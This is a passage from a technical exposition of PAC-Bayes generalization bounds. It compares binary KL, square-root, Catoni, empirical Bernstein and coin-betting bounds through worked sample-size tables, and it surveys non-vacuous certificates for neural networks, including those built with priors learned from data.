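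The square-root bound requires more examples than the binary KL bound, but the excess is smaller when the training error is above zero. In the next table, the target error is always three percentage points above the training error and the divergence is 500 nats. With the divergence fixed, the number of examples the square-root bound requires depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it is the same in every row.

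| Training error | Target risk | n, square root | n, exact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 283,300 | 16,700 | 17.0 |
| 2% | 5% | 283,300 | 41,900 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 13% | 283,300 | 119,200 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 28% | 283,300 | 223,200 | 1.3 |
| 47% | 50% | 283,300 | 283,100 | 1.0 |

When the error rate is near one half, the variance is close to that of a fair coin, and the square-root form is almost as tight as the exact binary KL form. The exact form also helps little on a noisy problem where the best predictors err a quarter of the time. For a predictor that fits its training data almost perfectly, as large neural networks often do, the choice of form can matter more than any other part of the calculation.

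Under the exact form, the network with a million binary weights needs 13.5 million images for a 5% guarantee instead of 139 million, if only one setting of the weights fits the data. For the birthday task, the divergence is ln M = 693 nats and the required sample size is about 13,680. This is only about 110 more than the union bound with the clean-record argument gives, and the difference comes from the ln(2√n) term.

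In Langford's margin example, the best posterior also changes, with the shift of the weight distribution rising from 25 to 27 because a lower training error now justifies a larger divergence. The certified sample size falls from 84,000 to 9,700. Langford's tutorial finds the best shift for a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained to have a large margin) by searching values from 1 to 100.

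The difference between the two bounds grows again for majority votes. People usually let all the predictors under Q vote instead of drawing one at random. Seeger notes that the vote can be wrong on an input only if at least half of the predictors, weighted by Q, are wrong on it, so its risk is at most 2R(Q). Certifying a risk of 5% for the vote this way requires certifying 2.5% for the random predictor. With 500 nats and no training errors, that takes 20,100 examples by the exact bound, twice as many as before, and 408,100 by the square-root bound, four times as many. The factor of 2 is a worst case, and Seeger observes that the averaged predictor often does better than the random one.

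Langford and colleagues had bounded a vote's error differently, by the fraction of training examples on which the vote is wrong or wins by less than a margin θ, plus a square-root penalty that grows with KL(Q‖P)/θ². With a uniform prior, KL(Q‖P) is only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats for a vote spread evenly over half the predictors.

They illustrated this with 10,000 artificial features, each of which matched the correct label 75% of the time, and between 10 and 150 training examples. When examples were few, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote one predictor at a time, chose a single feature that happened to be right on every training example. Putting all the weight on one feature gives a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A Gibbs posterior, which gives every feature some weight, kept the divergence low at every sample size.

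### The shortcut KL/ε

For a predictor without training errors, the binary KL bound suggests a rule that can be worked out by hand, n ≈ KL(Q‖P)/ε. In the running example this gives 10,000, within 1% of the exact 9,910.

The rule drops ln(2√n/δ), which is 8.3 nats here, and this alone would lower the sample size to 9,750. It also replaces −ln(1−ε) with ε, as Langford does for a single fixed predictor, which raises the sample size by 2.6%. At a 5% target, the two errors cancel when the divergence is about 310 nats. Above that, the rule overstates the sample size by at most 2.6%.

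Below 310 nats the rule gives too few examples, which is the more dangerous error. For 50 nats it gives 1,000 and the bound requires 1,115. For 5 nats the figures are 100 and 223. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero, so the rule gives no examples, but the bound requires 119. That is about twice the 59 required for a single fixed predictor, because the PAC-Bayes bound still includes ln(2√n).

The rule also fails when there are any training errors. At a training error of 2% it still gives a sample size of 10,000, while the exact answer is 41,900. The rule can be repaired by replacing the variance x(1−x) in the integral with x, which is nearly correct when errors are rare. The denominator becomes ε − r − r ln(ε/r), where r is the training error, and the rule gives 42,800, about 2% too high.

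### Closed forms for training neural networks

Anyone can invert the binary KL bound numerically in a fraction of a second, so closed formulas might seem to have lost their purpose. They remain useful for training. To make a network's guarantee as good as possible, people use the bound itself as the training objective and reduce it by gradient descent, and for that a formula is convenient. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, derived two new ones. Writing c for the right-hand side of the binary KL bound, r for r(Q) and R for R(Q), the first is

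R ≤ r + c + √(2rc).

It improves on a 2013 formula by Tolstikhin and Seldin, which has 2c where this has c. With no training errors it reduces to R ≤ c, so n = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/ε. This is the shortcut with the missing logarithm put back, and unlike the shortcut it is a guarantee. The second formula comes from kl(r‖R) ≥ (R−r)²/(2R(1−r)), which adds the factor 1−r to the sharper relaxation. In the running example the formulas compare as follows:

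| Formula | n, no training errors | n, 2% training error |
|---|---|---|
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, 2013 | 20,300 | 75,200 |
| Sharper relaxation with the factor 1−r | 20,300 | 55,400 |
| R ≤ r + c + √(2rc) | 10,170 | 50,900 |
| Exact | 9,910 | 41,900 |

No closed formula is tightest for every combination of r and c, and García-Pérez and colleagues map which one is tightest where. Their first formula is tightest when both are small, their second when the training error is large, and the old square-root formula in most other cases.

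They also show how to follow the gradient of the exact bound by differentiating the equation kl(r‖R) = c, without needing a formula for the bound itself. The gradient determines how much extra divergence removing one training mistake offsets. When the training error is 2% and the bound is 5%, removing one mistake offsets 0.95 nats. Under the square-root bound at the same percentages, it offsets only 0.12 nats. A network trained to minimise the square-root bound therefore stays too close to its prior and makes too many mistakes.

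The experiments show a similar effect with the sharper relaxation, which is the usual training objective. García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 600 units on all ten digits of MNIST, starting from a random Gaussian prior, and computed guarantees on the error rate with 97.5% confidence:

| Training objective | Trained on a smooth loss | Trained on the error rate | Error rate, with a tuned KL weight |
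|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper relaxation | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| R ≤ r + c + √(2rc) | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Exact bound | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The smooth loss is a bounded version of cross-entropy, which networks are usually trained on because the error rate cannot be differentiated. For the second column, the researchers estimated how the error rate changes with the smooth loss and used this to correct the gradient. The figures in the first column match the exact inversion of the binary KL bound in every row, so the formulas differ only in which network they lead to. The sharper relaxation led to a network with 30.1% training error and a divergence of 0.033 nats per example, while the new formula led to one with 17.4% and 0.065. When the researchers also tuned the weight of the KL term, all three objectives reached 31.5%. The new formulas therefore avoid a search over that weight,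 but they do not certify anything that the old one could not.

None of these networks could be certified at 5%, however many examples one had, because their training errors are already far above the target.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so random guessing errs 90% of the time. For a network with 9,946 parameters, the sharper relaxation gave an error bound of 84.1%, the new formula 74.5% and the exact bound 73.8%. For a slightly deeper network with 12,266 parameters, training with either formula left the posterior at the prior and the error bound above 90%, while training with the exact gradient gave a bound of 75.6%. The researchers describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but this is true only for priors chosen without data. They excluded priors learned from part of the data, arguing that on a task like this nearly all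 the learning happens in choosing the prior, which makes the method equivalent to holding out a test set.

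## 2003 to 2013: Catoni's bound, its free parameter and variance

McAllester had shown by 2003 that a Gibbs posterior minimises the square-root bound, but the strength of its reweighting depends on the bound itself and can be hard to find. In a preprint from the same year, the French mathematician Olivier Catoni put a number λ into the bound and fixed it before the data arrive. Alquier's tutorial starts from this version. For any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1−δ, every distribution Q satisfies

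R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / λ.

With t = λ/n, the average of exp(λ[R(h) − r(h)]) over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)), by the first step in the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality. The bound then follows as in McAllester's proof, by averaging over the prior, changing the measure with f = λ[R(h) − r(h)] and applying Markov's inequality. The term ln(2√n) does not appear because the exponent contains the gap R(h) − r(h) rather than its square.

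For a fixed λ, the best Q is the one with the smallest λr(Q) + KL(Q‖P). The identity behind the change of measure, applied to f = −λr(h), gives

λr(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_f) − ln W,

where W is the average of exp(−λr(h)) over the prior and P_f is the prior reweighted by exp(−λr(h)). W does not depend on Q, and the divergence on the right is zero only when Q = P_f. So the Gibbs posterior P(h)·exp(−λr(h))/W is the unique minimiser. At λ = 0 it is the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training errors. Each additional mistake multiplies a predictor's weight by exp(−λ/n).

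### The best λ

As λ increases, λ/(8n) rises and the KL term falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

λ = √(8n[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]).

Each term is then √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(8n)), and the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n)),

which is the square-root form without ln(2√n). Alquier's first worked example prints the formula for λ with the logarithm in the denominator, which is a slip. In the earlier example with 100 classifiers, that λ would give a bound of 49.8% instead of 32.2%.

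In the running example, KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) is 503 nats. With the best λ, the bound requires 100,600 examples if there are no training errors and 279,400 if the training error is 2%, slightly fewer than with Maurer's constant. The best λ is 0.2n in the first case and 0.12n in the second, but one has to choose λ before knowing the training error. Someone who sets λ = 0.2n, expecting no training errors, and then gets 2% needs 503,000 examples. Setting λ = 0.12n and then getting no training errors raises the requirement much less, from 100,600 to 119,800.

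### The 2007 bound

The early bound still rests on Hoeffding's inequality, so it still costs 200 examples per nat. Catoni (2006), in *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning*, a preprint whose main bound people usually cite from a 2007 monograph, replaced the inequality with an exact calculation. Write β for λ/n. If a predictor errs with probability R(h), the average of exp(−β × loss) on one example is exactly 1 − R(h)(1−e^(−β)). For n independent examples, the average of exp(−βn·r(h)) is therefore the nth power of this, and the quantity

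exp(n[−ln(1 − R(h)(1−e^(−β))) − β·r(h)])

has an average of exactly 1 over samples. Catoni had used an approximation at this point in earlier versions and found that the exact expression was both simpler and tighter. The usual steps now give, for any β fixed in advance and for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

For fixed β the Gibbs posterior with λ = βn minimises this bound too. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for n gives

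n ≥ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / [−ln(1 − ε(1−e^(−β))) − β·r(Q)],

provided that the denominator is positive. The running example shows how much depends on β:

| β | n, no training errors | n, 2% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,300 | 51,000 |
| 1 | 15,700 | 41,500 |
| 2 | 11,400 | 119,900 |
| 5 | 9,875 | no n is enough |
| β → ∞ | 9,807 | no n is enough |

As β tends to infinity, the bound for a posterior with no training errors becomes 1 − exp(−[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/n). This is the clean-record formula with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln M, and it needs 103 fewer examples than the binary KL bound, which has an additional ln(2√n) term. But the guarantee is worthless if Q makes any training errors. A cautious choice of β = 1 requires about 5,900 extra examples when there are no training errors, but is almost ideal when the training error is 2%.

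When the training error r is above zero, the best β for certifying a target ε is

β = ln[ε/(1−ε)] − ln[r/(1−r)],

the difference between the log odds of an error at the target and in training. For 2% and 5% it is 0.95, which gives 41,400 examples. This is also the number of nats that removing one training mistake was worth under the binary KL bound, while the early bound's 0.12 matches the square-root bound. A Gibbs posterior with β = 0.95 cuts a predictor's weight by 61% for each mistake, and one with β = 0.12 cuts it by only 11%.

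### Paying for the choice of β

The theorem covers only one β at a time, so it does not justify computing the bound for many values of β after training and reporting the smallest. The guarantee for each β may fail on a different 5% of samples, so the chance that at least one fails can be well above 5%, and picking the smallest bound favours those that have failed.

The problem disappears when a single predictor is fixed in advance. Catoni shows that the best β then depends only on n, δ and the predictor's risk, which is unknown but does not change with the sample. For a posterior, the best β depends on r(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which do change with the sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues list two papers that optimised such a parameter without accounting for its dependence on the sample, one by Hellström and Durisi in 2020 and one by Guedj and Pujol in 2021. Hellström and Durisi later repaired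 their result with a different argument.

The learner can choose β from a grid of m values fixed before seeing the data. If each value gets a share δ/m of the failure probability, all m guarantees hold together by the union bound. This adds ln m nats to the complexity term, or 2.3 nats for ten values. If the ten include β = 1 and the limit of infinite β, the running example needs 9,852 examples with no training errors and 41,700 with 2% training error, slightly fewer than under the binary KL bound.

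The grid's spacing matters as well as its size, because the best β may fall between two grid points. Alquier compares a grid of all whole numbers λ from 1 to n, which adds ln n to the complexity term, with the powers of e up to n, which add only about ln ln n but can miss the best λ by a larger factor. Catoni's infinite grid contains all powers α^k of a number α > 1, and the k-th power gets the share δ/((k+1)(k+2)). With α = 2 and 2% training error, the best grid point is λ = 2^15, which adds 5.6 nats, and the certified sample size is 43,200. Most of the increase over 41,400 comes from the gap between the best λ and the nearest power of 2.

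Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that one can also have every β at once. The binary KL divergence kl(r‖R) is the largest value, over all β > 0, of

−ln(1 − R(1−e^(−β))) − βr.

The binary KL bound is therefore Catoni's bound with β chosen after seeing the data, which adds the term ln(2√n). So the posterior that minimises the binary KL bound is a Gibbs posterior whose β depends on the data. One can look for it by updating Q and β in turn, but the bound is not convex in β and the search may end in a local minimum. Later work on the limits of such proofs found little room to improve on this family of bounds.

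### Linear forms

Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, the 2007 bound implies

R(Q) ≤ [β·r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n] / (1 − e^(−β)),

a weighted sum of the training error and the KL divergence per example. McAllester's 2013 tutorial uses a simpler version, which also follows from Catoni's because 1 − e^(−β) is at least β(1 − β/2). For any β between 0 and 2 fixed in advance,

R(Q) ≤ [r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(βn)] / (1 − β/2).

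With β = 1 this says that the risk is at most twice the training error plus twice the KL term per example. The next table gives each bound its best β, fixed in advance:

| Bound | Best β, no errors | n | Best β, 2% error | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni, early | 0.2 | 100,600 | 0.12 | 279,400 |
| McAllester, 2013 | 1 | 20,120 | 0.6 | 55,900 |
| Linear, with 1 − e^(−β) | ∞ | 10,060 | 0.92 | 43,100 |
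| Catoni, 2007 | ∞ | 9,807 | 0.95 | 41,400 |

McAllester's form is useful for rough planning despite its constant factor. Before training, the KL divergence is often uncertain by far more than a factor of 2, and the rule n = 2[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/ε can be calculated by hand. Unlike the square-root bound, it correctly halves n when the target ε doubles. It also gives a training objective with an explicit conversion rate between errors and nats.

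The simpler form does not improve the final certificate, and it loosens the bound most when the training error is substantial. With β = 1, the bound is always at least twice the training error, so a predictor that errs on 20% of its training examples gets a bound above 40%. A smaller β brings that factor closer to 1 but increases the amount each nat of KL adds to the bound. In 2017 Thiemann and colleagues proved a version that holds for all β between 0 and 2 at once, again with an added ln(2√n) term. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tightened it. When Thiemann's bound multiplies both the KL term and the training error by 2, theirs multiplies the KL term by 2 and the training error by 1.39.

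### Losses with small variance

The binary KL bound treats every loss as a coin flip with the same mean. This is exactly right for an error rate, where each loss is 0 or 1, but a graded loss, such as the size of a forecasting error, may have a much smaller variance. A bound that uses this smaller variance needs fewer examples.

*PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality* (Tolstikhin and Seldin, 2013) combines two bounds because the true variance is unknown. The first limits the risk by the training loss plus a margin that grows with the square root of the variance. The second limits the variance, averaged over Q, by the variance observed on the training examples. Each bound uses half of δ. Comparing the main terms, Tolstikhin and Seldin find that their bound can beat a relaxed form of the binary KL bound when the observed variance is below about 0.7 times the training loss. A 0–1 loss with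 error rate r has variance r(1−r), which at r = 2% is 98% of the loss, so a classifier with that error rate gains nothing.

Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, obtain a stronger bound from a betting game. To test the claim that a predictor's average loss is μ, a gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each example, bets part of it on the loss being above or below μ. If the stake is a fraction λ of the current wealth, the example multiplies that wealth by 1 + λ(loss − μ), where λ is negative for a bet on a low loss. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for a whole sequence, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A value of μ is therefore implausible if betting against it would have raised the gambler's wealth to 1/δ.

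In the PAC-Bayes version, each predictor has its own game. Let G(h) be the logarithm of the wealth that the best constant λ, chosen in hindsight, would have produced against the predictor's true risk. With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q and all sample sizes n at once, the average of G(h) over Q is at most

KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln[√π·Γ(n+1)/Γ(n+½)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The last term is close to ln √(πn). It covers the difference between the best λ in hindsight and a real betting strategy, which has to choose without seeing the future. Nobody has to run the strategy, because the proof needs only its existence.

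For 0–1 losses, G(h) is exactly n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)), so the bound implies the binary KL bound with √(πn) in place of 2√n. In the running example with no training errors, this reduces the required sample size from 9,910 to 9,908. More usefully, the bound holds for all sample sizes at once, so the learner may stop collecting data as soon as it reaches the target. The union bound over n added about 23 nats to allow this.

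The gain for graded losses can be much larger. The next table keeps the divergence at 500 nats and assumes that all predictors under Q have the same losses. The column for Tolstikhin and Seldin uses the constants from their experiments.

| Losses on the training examples | Average | Target | n, binary KL | n, Tolstikhin and Seldin | n, coin-betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 2% of examples, otherwise 0 | 2% | 5% | 41,900 | 90,600 | 41,900 |
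| 0.01 on half, 0.03 on half | 2% | 5% | 41,900 | 48,300 | 16,400 |
| 0.24 on half, 0.26 on half | 25% | 28% | 223,200 | 48,300 | 12,500 |

Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound helps only in the last row, where the loss is large but hardly varies. In the second row the variance is tiny, but their bound on the variance includes a penalty of about 2.3 × KL/n, which is far larger than the variance at these sample sizes. The same pattern appeared when they fitted linear predictors to a steep S-shaped curve with little noise, which produces a moderate loss with small variance. Their bound was tighter than the binary KL bound except for samples below about 1,000. In a separate comparison with a divergence of 18 nats, their bound's margin above the training loss was about 0.3 to 2.5 times that of the binary KL bound.

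Jang and colleagues' bound was consistently tighter than the earlier ones in their main experiments, which used small synthetic problems with a finite set of predictors. For a continuous set, such as the weights of a neural network, one has to estimate the average of G(h) by drawing predictors from Q. Their proven procedure divides the estimate by e, about 2.7, to guard against an unlucky draw. That raises the coin-betting figures in the last two rows to about 44,600 and 34,000, which removes the advantage over the binary KL bound in the second row. The bound has no known formula for its best posterior, and the Gibbs posterior may not be optimal for it.

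### Distance to the best predictor

The bounds described so far are certificates, which are upper limits on the risk computed from the data. Catoni also proved the first PAC-Bayes oracle bounds, which limit the excess risk, the difference between the learner's risk and the risk R(h*) of the best predictor h* in the set. Nobody can compute an oracle bound on the risk itself, because R(h*) is unknown. But an oracle bound gives, before any training, the number of examples that will bring the learner's risk close to R(h*), whatever R(h*) is.

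Alquier derives one from the early bound. The Gibbs posterior makes the right-hand side as small as any Q can, so it does at least as well as any distribution fixed in advance. For a fixed Q, the average of r(Q) over samples is just R(Q). In the version of the bound for averages, which has no ln(1/δ), the Gibbs posterior's average risk is therefore at most

R(Q) + λ/(8n) + KL(Q‖P)/λ

for every fixed Q. One can take Q to be the prior restricted to predictors whose risk is within η of the best. Its divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of that set, a quantity that also appears in recent work on estimating sample sizes before training. Suppose that the prior gives probability e^(−500) to predictors within one percentage point of the best. Then 156,250 examples are enough to bring the average excess risk down to five points. If the best predictor itself has that probability,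 the number is 100,000. Alquier's version that holds with 95% probability, not just on average, doubles the margin, because the training errors could mislead in either direction, and so needs about 403,000.

These bounds shrink like 1/√n, so halving the permitted excess risk quadruples n. A faster rate is possible if predictors that are nearly as good as h* also behave nearly like h*. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It requires a constant B such that, for every predictor h,

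average of [loss of h − loss of h*]² ≤ B·[R(h) − R(h*)].

For 0–1 losses, the left side is the probability that exactly one of the two predictors is wrong. The condition ensures that the difference between their losses has a small variance whenever their risks are close, even if both err often. Without it, h could have almost the same error rate as h* but err on entirely different inputs, and it would take many examples to tell which is better.

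If h* never errs, the condition holds with B = 1, because the loss of h* is always zero and the loss of h equals its square. In two-class problems with noisy labels, it also holds if h* predicts the more likely label for every input and the probability of that label always exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed margin. Suppose that each input's correct label is flipped with probability 10%. Disagreeing with h* on an input then raises the error probability there from 10% to 90%, so the excess risk is 0.8 times the probability of disagreeing, and B is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the flip probability is 40%, B is 5.

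The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, to the difference in losses instead of to the losses themselves. The penalty for random fluctuations is then proportional to the excess risk, so it can move to the left-hand side of the bound. In the early bound, λ/(8n) has to vanish, which limits λ to the order of √n. Here λ can be as large as n/(2B) (for B of at least one half) and the penalty still absorbs at most half of the excess risk. The average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is then at most

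2·[R(Q) − R(h*) + 2B·KL(Q‖P)/n]

for every fixed Q. If h* has prior probability e^(−500), the sample sizes are:

| Permitted average excess risk | General bound | No label noise (B = 1) | 10% of labels flipped (B = 1.25) | 40% of labels flipped (B = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 2.5 points | 400,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 1.25 points | 1,600,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |

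Under the Bernstein condition, halving the permitted excess risk only doubles n. With heavy noise, the constant is so large that the general bound needs fewer examples unless the permitted excess risk is below 2.5 points. In intermediate cases, the right side of the condition is B times the excess risk to the power 1/κ, for some κ of at least 1. The rate is then n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), and halving the permitted excess risk multiplies n by 2^(2−1/κ), which is 2 for κ = 1, 2.8 for κ = 2 and close to 4 for large κ.

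The λ in the proof depends on B and κ, which nobody knows in practice. Much of Catoni's preprint develops a procedure that estimates the right strength of reweighting from the data and reaches the best rate without knowing these constants. Catoni warns that such refined bounds are looser for small samples and recommends trying the simplest bounds first. Whether a sample is small depends on the number of examples relative to the complexity of the model.

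A learner's risk can approach the best possible risk at a fast rate while its certificate tightens more slowly. Suppose that 2% of labels are wrong, so the best predictor errs 2% of the time, and that the training error of Q is also 2%. With a divergence of 500 nats, the binary KL bound needs 41,900 examples to certify a risk of at most 5%. Certifying 3.5%, which halves the gap to the training error, takes 129,900 examples, about three times as many, because the certificate has to allow for random variation in the label noise. The oracle bound avoids this by comparing h with h* on the same examples, where most of the noise cancels. Alquier notes that certificates with the fast rate exist for the excess risk of a predictor with the fewest training errors, but that PAC-Bayes posteriors are more complicated.

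## 2001 to 2021: neural networks and priors learned from data

The running example assumes a divergence of 500 nats. For a neural network trained in the usual way, the divergence from a prior fixed before training tends to be thousands of nats or more, and even the tightest bound above cannot offset that. Most of the progress on certificates for neural networks has therefore come from reducing the divergence, first with broad posteriors and better placed priors, and later with priors learned from some of the data.

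### Why a trained network is far from its prior

If P and Q are both Gaussians in which the weights vary independently, each weight adds its own share to the divergence. If training had to fix each of 471,000 weights to within a tenth of its prior standard deviation, each would add 1.8 nats, for a total of about 850,000. Certifying a risk of 5% would then take 16.6 million examples, even with no training errors. With 55,000 examples, a 5% certificate allows a divergence of at most about 2,800 nats, or 0.006 per weight. A weight reaches that average if its mean moves by 0.11 prior standard deviations and its variance stays the same.

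A wider prior shrinks the term for the distance the weights moved, but the logarithmic term grows unless Q is about as wide. When training moves a weight by 0.11 standard deviations, the random noise in that weight is about nine times as large as the movement. The certificate therefore requires a network that still classifies well when noise of that size is added to all its weights at once, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

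The prior also needs a centre, and Dziugaite and Roy used the network's random initial weights. This is legitimate because those weights are drawn without using the data. A prior centred at zero would increase the KL divergence to account for the initial weights, although they contain no information about the data. Dziugaite and Roy drew them with a standard deviation of 0.04. At the prior variance with which they began their optimisation, about 0.0025, the initial weights alone would contribute roughly 118,000 nats. In principle one could instead spread Q over renumberings of the hidden units, as with the binary weights. For one layer of 600 units this saves at most ln 600!, or about 3,200 nats, and Dziugaite and Roy judged the calculation infeasible. With the prior centred at the initial weights, the KL divergence depends on how far each weight moves in training and how precisely it must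 be set, summed over all the weights.

### The first certificates

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp trained small networks to minimise the sum of their squared error and a KL divergence, but computed no bounds. Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, applied a PAC-Bayes bound to networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. After training, they tested each weight separately to find how far it could move before the training error rose by more than about one percentage point. They centred a Gaussian posterior at the trained weights, with a wider spread for weights that could move further. They scaled all the spreads by a single factor, chosen so that networks with weights drawn from the posterior had a training error close to that of the original. The resulting bounds were at least an order of magnitude tighter than the best ones for networks with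 fixed weights.

This method does not carry over to large networks, because almost any single weight in them can change a great deal without any effect on the training error. Dziugaite and Roy therefore adjusted all the means and variances together. They first trained each network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which follows the slope of the loss on small random batches of data. Then they ran 200,000 further steps on the square-root bound itself, and finally they evaluated the binary KL bound. A union bound let them pick the prior variance from a fine grid after training, for about 12 nats. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. Their task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in 55,000 MNIST images, and the confidence was 96.5%:

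| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q‖P), nats | Bound on the error | Test error of the random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Two of 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

With five times as many weights, the divergence grew by only two thirds. For the last row, Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with coin flips, and the network still fitted its training data almost perfectly, with 0.7% errors. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error would be nearly the same for real and random labels. The PAC-Bayes bound differs because fitting the random labels made the divergence from the prior about 40 times as large.

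The random version of the first network misclassified 2.8% of its training examples. If its divergence stayed at 5,144 nats, the binary KL bound would require about 860,000 examples to certify an error rate of at most 5%, while MNIST has 70,000 in total.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed a network after training instead of retraining it for the bound, and used a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. On MNIST they took LeNet-5, an early image network with 431,000 weights, set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero and stored the rest with four bits each. Allowing for the noise that the remaining weights can tolerate reduced the network's effective size to 6.23 KiB, or about 35,000 nats. With 60,000 images, the bound on the error rate was 46%.

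ImageNet is much harder, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used MobileNet, a network designed to be small, and removed two thirds of its parameters. The pruned network had an effective size of 350 KiB, or 2.0 million nats, which gave an error bound of 96.5%. Its actual error on validation images was about 40%. Given its training error of 35%, certifying an error of 50% at the same divergence would take about 43 million images. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB. By the binary KL formula, that bound would be about 33%. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) used better compression to lower the MNIST bound to 11.55% and the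 ImageNet bound to 94.1%.

### Learning the prior from some of the examples

P may depend on any examples that do not enter the bound, so one can split the n examples, use m of them to choose the prior and compute the bound on the other n − m. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) credits Seeger with the idea. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor applied it to support vector machines in 2006, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012. The binary KL bound then becomes

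kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ)] / (n−m),

where r(Q) is now the error on the n − m examples that the prior has not seen.

For Gaussians of equal width the effect on the divergence is easy to picture. In the running example, 500 nats meant that the mean of Q lay 32 standard deviations from the mean of P. If a first round of training moves the centre of the prior to within 6.3 standard deviations of the final weights, the divergence is 20 nats. The certificate for a 5% target then needs far fewer examples:

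| Divergence left after learning the prior | Examples in the bound, no errors | Examples in the bound, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 nats (prior not learned) | 9,910 | 41,900 |
| 100 nats | 2,100 | 8,910 |
| 20 nats | 523 | 2,270 |
| 5 nats | 223 | 1,000 |
| 0 nats | 119 | 565 |
| One fixed predictor, test-set bound | 59 | 247 |

The 523 examples are in addition to those used to learn the prior. If a prior good enough to leave only 20 nats takes 5,000 examples, the total is 5,523 and the split saves 4,390. If it takes more than 9,387, the split increases the total. With 2% errors, that threshold rises to about 39,600. As a rough rule, the split helps when it lowers the divergence per example in the bound, so giving up half of the examples helps if the divergence falls by more than half. Ambroladze and colleagues found that it often did not fall that far. The potential gain is much larger,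 though, for a network whose weights have moved thousands of nats from where they started.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that, for bounds linear in the KL divergence, a prior learned from part of the sample can give a tighter bound than the best prior fixed in advance, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. This best prior is the average of the posteriors that the learning algorithm would produce over all possible samples. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it depends on the unknown distribution.

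Their example is a linear classifier with a few informative inputs and many that are pure noise. The algorithm goes through 100 examples once, with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the earliest examples leave the most noise in the final weights. That noise cannot be predicted before seeing the data, so a prior fixed in advance gives a vacuous bound. But the first 24 examples account for 98% of the noise's variance. A prior learned from them is centred close to the final weights, and the bound computed on the other 76 examples is about 15%.

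Dziugaite and colleagues expected the same in neural networks, where the first steps of training also strongly influence the result. They centred Q at the weights of a network trained on all the data. For the prior, they trained a second network from the same initial weights on only the first part of the data, in the same order. The best bound on MNIST was about 11%. In all three of their settings, the best results came from a prior trained on some of the data. The bound loosened as they lowered the training error, because the end of training moved the weights in ways that the second network's weights did not predict. When they trained a network to minimise the bound itself, the bound on CIFAR-10 was about 23% and the actual error about 20%.

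Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, got much closer to the test error. They learned the prior's mean by ordinary training on part of the data and started the posterior there. Then they trained the posterior on all of the data with a PAC-Bayes objective and computed the certificate on the part that the prior had not seen. The next table gives, for each setting, the training objective with the tightest certificate:

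| Data and network | Prior centred at | KL per example | Certificate | Test error of the random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | initial weights | 0.138 | 31.55% | 9.21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | weights learned from half the data | 0.001 | 2.79% | 2.02% |
| MNIST, convolutional | initial weights | 0.104 | 21.65% | 5.13% |
| MNIST, convolutional | weights learned from half the data | 0.0001 | 1.55% | 1.04% |
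| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | weights learned from half the data | 0.0007 | 19.54% | 16.86% |
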